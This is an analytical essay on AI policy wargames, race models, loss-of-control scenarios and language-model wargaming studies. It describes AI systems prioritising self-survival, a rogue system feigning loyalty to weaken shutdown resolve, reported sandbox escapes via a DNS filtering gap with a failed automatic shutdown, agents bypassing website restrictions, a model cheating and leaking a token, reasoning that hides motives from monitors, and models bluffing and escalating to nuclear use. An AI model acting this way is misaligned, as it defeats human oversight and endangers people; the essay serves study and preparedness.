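Much of the advice depended on whether players thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did recommended a more aggressive response, even if it made relations between the United States and China somewhat less stable and even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about losing to China than about dangers to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The advice also depended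 on how each player defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought was left.

The most useful result of the RAND exercises so far is that players' advice went together with their beliefs about how long an AI advantage would last. The runs do not show that the beliefs caused the advice, because players brought their beliefs with them. An official who already favoured confronting China might believe in a lasting advantage because it supports that policy. RAND could test this by running the scenario with two intelligence reports, assigned to groups at random, one stating that the leader's advantage is likely to last for decades and the other that it would disappear within a year. If the advice still split along the same lines within each group, the players' politics would matter more than the intelligence.

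The strength of the pattern is also hard to tell. The key takeaways describe what participants "often" advocated, which might mean four runs in six or a few vocal people in each. People in a group of about a dozen influence one another, so the six discussions provide less evidence than roughly 80 independent opinions would.

Viral Uplift (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is about a different race, in which several governments and other groups are trying to acquire biological weapons designed with AI. It reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists, in which the accidental release of one of these weapons, a virus, causes a pandemic. The players again divided according to their view of the technology, in this case whether AI makes biological attacks somewhat easier or changes them completely. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue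 the people likely to misuse them. They thought the most important thing to build was better biological surveillance and early warning. That is sensible, but the story opens with an undetected pandemic, which would lead most people to the same conclusion.

In late 2025 Girven promised reports on other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, and eventually a synthesis of them all. The synthesis might note that in both Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift, the players' recommendations depended on technical questions that a cabinet can't settle by discussion. Governments could answer some of these in advance, for example by measuring how much a given model helps a novice with laboratory work. It is much harder to predict whether an AGI lead would last, as the wide range of outcomes in Sytsma's simulations suggests.

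Wider conclusions about the format also need caution, because the reports on Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift cover only 16 of RAND's hundreds of runs. Those 16 may be typical, but readers can't easily check.

Some of the players have been officials of governments that would be affected by an AI race without leading it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that used RAND's method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a simulated crisis. These players are a better guide to how a European cabinet might react than students would be. They also had to consider what a country should do when others own most of the compute,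 a question that players of Two Moonshots and Intelligence Rising don't face.

### When the AI has a seat at the table

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which somebody plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing that role one afternoon. About a dozen people took part, and a facilitator from the project ran the session. The other roles included a president and a White House chief of staff, and one man represented everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months. At least at the start, AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did.

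A dice roll set the AI's values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its makers want. Adler's roll gave him an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose. Rolling dice is a fair way to handle this uncertainty, because it keeps the umpire from quietly assuming that the AI is safe or that it isn't. But someone had to decide what each face meant. If four faces in six produce a dangerous AI, most games will involve one, and the number of bad endings will mainly reflect that decision.

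The project has also varied the scenario, and one player has described two versions. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily after it led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. In the second, the AIs won easily. China was the competent and worried country in that version, but it refused to accept American dominance, and the American government and companies behaved as the players expected them to in real life.

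An example with invented numbers shows why it might matter so much which country is cautious. Suppose advanced AI would bring 100 units of benefits. If the race goes ahead, the United States gets 90 and China 10, but there is a 20% risk that an AI takes over and both get nothing. A deal would remove the risk and split the benefits equally. On average, racing is worth 72 to the United States and 8 to China. China gains from any deal that gives it more than 8, so it would agree to nearly anything a cautious American president proposes. If a cautious Chinese leader proposes the equal split, the United States would have to give up an average of 72 for a certain 50. It would accept only if it counted an AI takeover as a loss of more than 110 units instead of zero.

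The American advantage in compute accounts for most of the difference, so this result depends on a measured fact as well as on the players. In the first version, even partners such as Brazil would not support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

But these are single runs, and the second began only about nine months before AI became superintelligent, which left China very little time. One organiser thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly. The player who wrote about the games doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the one in the exercise, whose persuasiveness caused much of the damage.

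At one point in the second version, missiles destroyed data centres. This left the world with far fewer chips, so each month of new production in Taiwan made up a larger share of the remaining stock, and the island became even more important. A planner listing the effects of such an attack could easily stop at the lost computing power, so this is a good example of what a game can add. The attack also resembles the military action taken by losing teams in Intelligence Rising. It is mildly encouraging that two games with different designers and rules produced something similar, although their players come from overlapping circles.

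### The same race on paper

Game theorists can model an AI race without human players. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one. Accelerating means getting AGI sooner by putting less effort into reducing its risks. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. Both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks in the same way.

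A simplified version, again with invented numbers, makes the logic easier to follow. Let *A* be 100 and *B* be 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it is first 80% of the time. An AGI developed carefully does no harm, while one developed in haste harms each country by *D*, whoever built it.

If both countries are careful, each expects the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, minus 0.8 times the harm from a hasty AGI, which arrives 80% of the time. The table gives the results when that harm is small and when it is large.

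| Cost of a hasty AGI to each country | Both careful | One accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 20 | 60 each | 68 for the faster country, 20 for the careful one | 40 each |
| *D* = 60 | 60 each | 36 for the faster country, −12 for the careful one | 0 each |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival is careful (68 rather than 60) or accelerates (40 rather than 20). Both therefore accelerate and get 40, although both would have got 60 if they had been careful. In the second row, a country does better to be careful if its rival is careful, because accelerating would lower its payoff from 60 to 36. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it does better to accelerate too, since 0 is better than −12. Mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects of the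 other.

By accelerating first, a country gains (*p* − ½)(*A* − *B*) − *pD*, where *p* is its chance of beating a careful rival. With the numbers above, this is 24 − 0.8*D*, so accelerating first is worthwhile only when *D* is below 30. If the rival is accelerating, joining it gains 24 − 0.2*D*, which is positive when *D* is below 120. When *D* is between 30 and 120, an agreement not to accelerate can hold if each side trusts the other to keep it.

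Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result. If the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risks, countries are likely to race. If the perceived risks are greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. They conclude that incentives will continue to favour speed until countries design ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from another prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes accumulating dangers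 to everyone, such as misuse, AI that does not behave as intended, or the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Repetition fails to help in Root's model, which is a little surprising because it can help in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, where a country that cheats today can expect to be punished tomorrow. With *D* at 20, a country that cheats once gains 8 units (68 instead of 60) and then loses 20 in every later round (40 instead of 60). Cooperation can last if each country values the next round at least about 29% as much as the present one. This reasoning assumes that the next round resembles the present one. That may not hold in a race that ends with a wonder weapon, since the winner could be strong enough to ignore any punishment, which may explain Root's result.

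### What each approach holds fixed

The choices open to each side differ even between the two RAND models. In one, a country can be careful or fast, and in the other it can cooperate or sabotage. Each model's predictions follow from these fixed options, whereas players in a game can propose new ones. In Two Moonshots, players proposed speeding up American AI by investing more, easing energy regulation and sharing classified data, none of which requires cutting safety work. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country speeds up by taking resources away from safety, so it cannot go faster while staying equally careful.

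| | Who can act | How AI progress is decided | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Two governments and two companies | Research choices on a fixed technology tree | Anything, at two policy actions a turn |
| Day After AGI | One government's advisers | The script | Discuss prepared options and recommend |
| AI Futures exercise | Governments, companies, the safety community and the AI | The *AI 2027* forecast | Whatever fits the character |
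| Model of Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | One country is certain to develop AGI | Choose once between two speeds |

The model's assumption of equal information fits the games even less well. Its two countries agree about the value of AGI and the size of the risk, but the players in Two Moonshots could not agree on this within a single government, and they spent much of their two hours considering whether the claims in front of them were true. The model also leaves out companies, assuming that countries guide what they do, although bringing companies and governments into line was one of the main difficulties in Intelligence Rising.

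Abraham and colleagues call their model mathematically neutral, which is true of the algebra but not of the assumption that exactly one country develops AGI. That assumption treats second place as a fixed payoff rather than a delay of a few months. A reader who expects the follower to catch up quickly can still adjust the payoffs to reflect this. If *B* rises from 20 to 80 and *D* stays at 20, accelerating first brings a loss of 10 units instead of a gain of 8, and the dilemma disappears.

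The main advantage of a mathematical model is that anyone can change an assumption they dislike and see what follows, whereas a reader who dislikes a ruling in Intelligence Rising cannot run the game again with a different one. The model also gives the same answer every time from the same assumptions, while a group of advisers might recommend something else on another occasion.

The two methods agree that a great deal depends on how the value of being first compares with the risk of hurrying. Players who believed in a lasting advantage behaved roughly as a country with a large *A* does in the model, and those who feared for humanity behaved like one with a large *D*. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both pieces of work come from the same RAND centre, and Joel Predd, who co-wrote the report on Two Moonshots, also commented on the model. The scenario's designers probably also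 had the first-mover question in mind when they wrote it.

The organisers could easily make a sharper comparison by having each player write down, before the discussion, how much coming first and coming second are each worth, how likely the United States is to win at each speed, and how bad a hasty AGI would be. They could then use the model to calculate a recommendation from each player's numbers and compare it with the one she makes two hours later. If her numbers favour caution but she votes to race, she was influenced by something the model leaves out, such as a colleague's argument or the fear of telling a president to come second.

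## Games about losing control of AI

In most games about an AI race, the AI is a prize that governments and companies compete for. Once people lose control of it, it becomes a side in the contest, and nobody knows how to play that side. An American playing China's leaders may do it badly, but she can study their speeches and their actions in earlier crises, and a former diplomat at the table can correct her. No AI system has such a record as an independent power. The designers don't know what it would want, how capable it would be, or whether its many copies would act together, so they have to choose, and their choices determine much of what happens in the rest of the game.

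### Who plays the AI

The simplest way to represent the AI is for the designers to script its actions in advance and tell the players about them in a briefing. Every group then faces the same AI, so the organisers can compare runs, and the designers don't have to explain its goals. But a scripted AI can't react. If the players cut off a data centre, it doesn't move its copies elsewhere, and if they offer it a deal, it doesn't answer. Such a game can show what a government would lack in a crisis of this kind, but not whether its responses would work.

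A person playing the AI can react, as Adler did in the AI Futures Project's exercise. The player can lie to the company that built the AI, wait for a better moment, or play two governments off against each other. Human limits make the AI too weak in some ways, since the player can hold only one conversation at a time and can try only attacks that a clever person might think of in half an hour. The AI may also be too strong if the organisers have told everybody that it is superhumanly persuasive, because the other players may give in when the rules seem to require it. The player is also likely to scheme, because that is how rogue AIs behave in films, whereas a real system might do great damage through an ordinary mistake.

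An AI model can also play the rogue AI. It can run as many copies and work at machine speed, so the designers don't have to invent those abilities. But its abilities are those of today's model, and the game is usually about a later one. A model told to play a rogue AI is also acting out a character it probably learned from the same stories, and models have other weaknesses in any role.

AI companies test models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and watch whether they stay inside. These tests are the closest thing to a game in which the AI plays itself instead of being played by a person, although its opponents are mostly filters and monitoring software. Unlike tabletop exercises, they carry the risk that a model actually escapes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised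 parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

Designers can treat the AI's aims as unknown and vary them between groups of players. One group might face a system that tries to survive, another a system that tries only to finish its task, and a third a system that has malfunctioned. If all three groups ask for the same things, that finding depends less on the designers' guess about the AI's aims.

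### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

RAND scripted the AI in Robot Insurgency, one of its two-hour Day After exercises. RAND ran the game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and Predd and colleagues published the results that October.

In the first turn, the president's senior advisers learn that a huge cyberattack has struck computer-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The advisers discuss how to respond, including whether to use military force or shut down digital systems.

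The second turn takes place a week later. The government now has confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are acting on their own, for example by taking over factories. Nobody knows their motives, and they do not communicate.

The four groups filled 50 seats, 17 with current or former government officials and 33 with analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials sat in the fourth run, which had no analysts, while the third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, so a difference between two groups could have several causes. They chose the analysts partly for their familiarity with AI, and these players probably accepted the premise more readily than most cabinets would.

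In all four runs the players argued about who was behind the attack, because the best response depended on the culprit. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation.

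An example with invented numbers shows how much the advisers gain from knowing the culprit. Suppose they think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be responsible. Confronting China causes 20 units of harm if China is guilty and 100 if it isn't, because the AI keeps spreading while the two countries prepare for war. Cooperating with China causes 60 units if China is guilty and 10 if it isn't. On average, confrontation causes 60 units of harm and cooperation 35, so the advisers should cooperate unless they are at least about 70% sure of China's guilt. If they knew the culprit, they could always choose the better option, and the average harm would fall by 20 units to 15. If each day of delay adds 4 units, they should wait at most five days for the answer. In the scenario it takes a week, so they should cooperate without waiting.

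The players also looked for "no-regret options", steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Such steps also give the advisers more time. If they cut the daily loss from delay in the example from 4 to 2, the advisers can justify waiting ten days.

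The players found it harder to shut machines down than they had hoped. They wanted to switch off the most dangerous ones and leave the rest running, but did not know which those were or whether the government could switch them off. Lacking a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Some suggested building physical switches into robots and vehicles, but many of these are made abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to agree. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights, and a switch that could stop every delivery robot in a city would be an attractive target for attackers.

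The players had no plan, and said that the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for one. In the second turn every group wanted to attack the AI, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that the government would need to organise any response. Players in two runs disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy suspect machines. All four groups wanted to set up a back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis. They also worried that China or another state might exploit the chaos.

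### What the script supplied

Many players concluded that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Predd and colleagues attribute this conclusion to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario, which the designers had decided. If the designers had put the agents in three data centres instead, the same players might have recommended unplugging all three. The players also wanted experts on the psychology of AI systems, partly because the scenario gave them an AI that never communicated and whose motives nobody knew.

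The same is true of the players' wish for faster attribution. The script withheld the culprit in the first turn, and almost any group would have asked who it was. The conflict between the players' responses is more informative. The designers had not told anyone that cooperation with China would be impossible after a military mobilisation, and the players worked this out from their own knowledge of governments. However, the prepared options may have made the choices look less compatible than they are.

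The lack of any means of selective shutdown in the game is limited evidence that the real government lacks one too. The players included former deputy secretaries and other senior appointees, who would probably have known of a well-rehearsed national procedure. But senior officials don't always know what their departments' engineers can do, and two-thirds of the players were analysts.

The news in the second turn is also the same whatever the advisers recommended in the first, so no group had to ask China for help a week after threatening it. Putting a group in that position would test the finding better than another discussion would, and it would only require someone to play China.

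In some future runs, RAND intends to give players a way to trace the attack quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, and to let them criticise a response plan written beforehand. If it assigns groups to these versions at random, it could learn whether fast attribution improves the players' advice or only shifts their disagreement to another issue.

### Five futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day event for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. It had no opposing teams or umpire, so it was closer to scenario planning than to a wargame.

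Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how they built the scenarios, all set in 2030. They combined five possible rates of AI progress with two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations, and chose five:

- AI progress stalls and systems become more reliable.
- AI is very capable but short of AGI, and people hand over more and more decisions to it.
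- Two or more actors have superintelligent AI, far beyond human ability, and can control it.
- A single actor has controllable superintelligence.
- One or more superintelligent systems are beyond anybody's control.

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence because the organisers preferred extreme cases that governments neglect, so the proportion is not an estimate of its likelihood. They also left out the stage at which AI roughly matches people, because they expected it to be short. This greatly affects the last scenario by removing the period in which people might still win. The rogue system can already outthink humanity when it appears, and by then, according to the report, it is most likely too late to stop it.

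The Canadian exercise's recommendation to prevent such systems through international agreement follows almost directly from how strong its AI was. RAND's players faced a weaker AI and came away wanting switches, backups and response plans. Most of the difference between the two exercises comes from how strong the designers made the AI, more than from any disagreement between Canadians and Americans about policy.

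The Ottawa scenario includes a danger that RAND's script leaves out, a rogue system that pretends to be loyal. The system gives one power useful advice and new technology, and uses persuasion to weaken people's resolve to shut it down. An umpire would find this hard to handle, but a government that trusted such a system would never hold the crisis meeting that opens Robot Insurgency.

Both exercises led to calls for stronger cyber defences, emergency plans, backups that don't depend on the internet, and cooperation with rivals. This overlap is only modest confirmation, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota refer readers to work on countering a rogue AI by Michael Vermeer of RAND, who helped write the report on Robot Insurgency.

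### How much control is lost

Definitions of "loss of control" differ widely. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that cheats on a test arguably already meets that definition. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a narrower definition, in which systems are outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

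Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to sort this out by collecting scenarios. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then proposed three degrees of loss of control according to how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop:

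- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as when humanity dies out.

A threshold of about $1.4 billion in economic losses separates the first two. A 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation.

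Robot Insurgency belongs in the middle category and might be moving toward the top one. The last Ottawa scenario is strict loss of control, and an AI takeover in the AI Futures exercise comes close to it. None of these exercises makes a deviation its main subject. The literature that designers draw on has the same gap, since even the least costly of the 12 priced scenarios costs about $30 billion, some twenty times the threshold. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, though Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because it is unusually easy to price.

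One weakness of the study's scale for game designers is that it uses the same economic estimate for both severity and persistence, because persistence could not be priced separately. A blackout that engineers repair in a day and a slow corruption of records that takes years to undo would get the same rating if they cost the same, although a cabinet would experience them quite differently. The study also leaves out human disempowerment, in which people lose influence over decisions, because its effects are too uncertain to price.

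### A slow loss at the table

A gradual loss of control would need a different sort of game, because no single event would bring the advisers into the room. Two ideas from these reports could supply the rules. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and permissions that a trigger, such as a system with the wrong aims or an ordinary malfunction, could cause a loss of control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's second scenario describes the pressure that leads to this state. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind, while one that adopts it too widely becomes fragile, and people there may no longer make the decisions that matter.

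In such a game, two teams could each play a country and decide every year how many public systems, from tax offices to power grids, to hand over to AI agents. Suppose each system handed over is worth 1 unit a year, but there is a 5% chance each year that something goes badly wrong. Because the systems depend on one another, the damage equals the square of the number handed over. A country by itself does best by handing over 10 systems, which gains 10 units a year and loses 5 on average (5% of 100), leaving 5.

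The result changes if the countries compete, so that each gains 1 more unit for every system by which it leads its rival and loses 1 for every system by which it trails. Each country now does best to hand over 20 systems, whatever the other does. The average loss rises to 20 and cancels the whole benefit, so both countries end up with 0. A country that stopped at 10 while its rival went on to 20 would do worse, at −5. Neither team makes an obvious mistake in any year, and someone writing the after-action report could defend every decision.

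The organisers would learn most from watching when somebody first tries to take back control of a system, and whether anyone is left who could run it. They would also need patience, because with a 5% chance of an accident each year, about 60% of ten-year games would end without one. The players in those games might conclude that they had managed the risk well. The multi-year games that Marshall proposed are a better model for this than a two-hour crisis.

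Another version could start with small incidents, of which there are now many real examples. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems. Another incident later that month involved an internal model that published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Organisers could give players such reports one at a time, mixed with some false alarms, and see which report finally prompts a minister to act.

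### OpenAI's autumn pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model was trying to answer a question in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

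IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October and was the company's second in three months. The first, in August, followed the Hugging Face break-in.

On Stix and colleagues' scale, the September incident was a deviation. It arguably meets the EU's definition of loss of control but not that of the *International AI Safety Report*, because staff could stop the run and eventually did. It also differs from Robot Insurgency in ways a game designer should notice. The model's motive was not a mystery, since it was apparently trying to finish its work. Nobody died, and the incident would not have led to a crisis cabinet meeting. The failure was in a shutdown procedure, which is much the kind of tool RAND's players wished they had.

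OpenAI had described such a procedure a month earlier, in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitors must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must halt the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If those rules covered the September run, the alert was on time and the halt was about two hours late.

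In November OpenAI set out stricter safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that model output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order. The automatic stop is the more relevant change, because most of the delay in September came before anybody stopped the run, but it is also the kind of step that failed. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its strongest models continually test the containment, which should expose some faults before an incident does.

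The safeguards meet some of the needs that RAND's players identified.

| What the players lacked | What OpenAI has described | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|
| A way to stop particular systems | Fast halt orders and automatic stops for its own research runs | Any hold over copies running elsewhere, or over robots and power stations |
| Attribution | Monitoring of all internal use of models with tools | A way for a victim to trace an unknown agent to its owner |
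| A plan written beforehand | Time limits for handling alerts | A national plan covering every developer |
| Rapid analysis of a rogue model | Public reports on its own incidents | Government staff able to check them |
| Backup infrastructure and secure communications | Nothing | Work for governments and utilities |

Attribution is the need that events have most clearly confirmed. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and the authorities heard of it only in September. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of damage. RAND's script allowed one week to trace a worldwide attack, which seems optimistic when a government can take three months to learn of a fairly harmless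 intrusion by an American company's agent.

The plan is further along, though only inside companies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, as an aspiration. A government could learn from such documents what a company has done to contain a model, but not what to do about one that has escaped.

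The players also wanted to understand a rogue AI's intentions. Inside a laboratory, staff can read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and OpenAI's monitors rely partly on this. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the company's training is meant to keep models from learning to hide their intentions there. An escaped agent would not have to share its reasoning.

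The September incident would make a good exercise. It lasted less than three hours, so a laboratory could replay it in real time with its own night shift, using the real alert and a shutdown that fails silently. The exercise would test whether the person who acknowledges the alert checks that the automatic system worked or assumes that it did. The laboratory could repeat it with different staff, and would not have to guess what the AI wanted.

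## Language models as players and umpires

Wargames with human players are slow. The Intelligence Rising team took four years to run 43 games, and few organisers can run enough games to detect anything but a large effect. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months with human players. By running each of two versions of a scenario 1,000 times, a researcher could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in how often players choose some action. Games played by language models also produce a written record of every turn, which human organisers often fail to keep.

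*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that armed forces have begun to use language models in open-ended wargames, in which players describe their moves in ordinary language. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes a platform for such games that lets intelligence officers practise working with AI assistants at low risk.

### How a model plays a turn

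In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Before play begins, a role prompt tells each model which country it leads, what kind of leader it is and what is at stake. One country has better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other has the stronger army and a leader who tolerates risk.

Each turn starts with the state of the world, including who controls the disputed territory and how the opponent has behaved recently. Each model assesses the situation in writing and forecasts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intention, which the opponent will see, and chooses an action, which can differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions run from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models see them described in words, without numbers. Neither model learns the other's choice until both have committed.

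A computer program then adjudicates. It has a small probability of replacing a model's action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an officer acting without orders. The program reports the accident only to the side that had it. It then updates the state of the world, and the next turn begins.

In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had often announced more aggressive moves than it made. On turn 19, Google's Gemini 3 Flash treated this as a pattern of bluffing and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. The accident rule then turned the strikes into a full nuclear war.

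Open-ended games have no fixed list of actions, so an umpire has to interpret what the players write. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduces Snow Globe, a system in which a model, a person or both together can carry out each stage of a game, from writing the scenario to umpiring and analysing the result. One of the trial games was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident.

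### Early results

For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran crisis simulations with five models. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in a few cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when. They warned against using such games to predict real events. Stanford HAI pointed out that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that reinforces the answers people prefer.

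Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan crisis scenario to both language models and experts, and found notable differences in strategic preferences. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Unlike the experts, the models did not properly account for the kind of opponent they faced.

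*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game that had a different result. One American team relied on AI and another on human judgment during a conflict over Taiwan. The China team moved more aggressively against the AI team, apparently because that team seemed to want to minimise confrontation. The human team gave up two small islands as indefensible but sent ships to run the Chinese blockade. Americans played China, so a Chinese leadership might react differently to a cautious AI.

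These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and all of this work came before models could complete long tasks reliably.

### Payne's 21 games

Payne ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 16. The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

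Deadlines made a large difference. Some scenarios told the models that the game would end on a certain turn, and others did not.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

*(The three games in which a model played itself are not included.)*

In its four games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. In its eight games with a deadline, it became aggressive and won six. Its opponents, used to its restraint, did not anticipate the change. If deadlines had no effect and the six wins fell at random among the twelve games, GPT-5.2 would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. However, Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of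 the change.

Payne thinks GPT-5.2's training on human feedback may have given it a high threshold for escalation that enough pressure can overcome. He can't verify this, because OpenAI does not publish the details of the model's training.

### Where does the escalation come from?

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results when they simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. They let the players set their own goals and write their own moves. The two sides carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

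They hypothesize that the objectives written into a game, rather than a tendency in the models, produce the escalation. They acknowledge that they have little evidence. They ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne's, their game left goals open and let players write their own moves. They do not know which of these differences mattered.

Payne's transcripts partly support them. At least one of his scenarios stated that the opportunity "may not come again", and Claude cited this instruction when it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. But the transcripts also show that the choice of model matters. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

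Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models escalate because of their training data. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach the public texts that companies use for training. This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it directly. It is also compatible with League and Dawson's hypothesis, because an instruction to win could lead a model to draw on that literature.

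League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model. Some runs would offer a menu of actions and others would allow free-form moves, and both kinds would be run with and without a set goal. If nuclear use were common whenever the game set a goal and rare otherwise, the goal would be the likely cause. The experiment could not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because every run would use a model with the same training.

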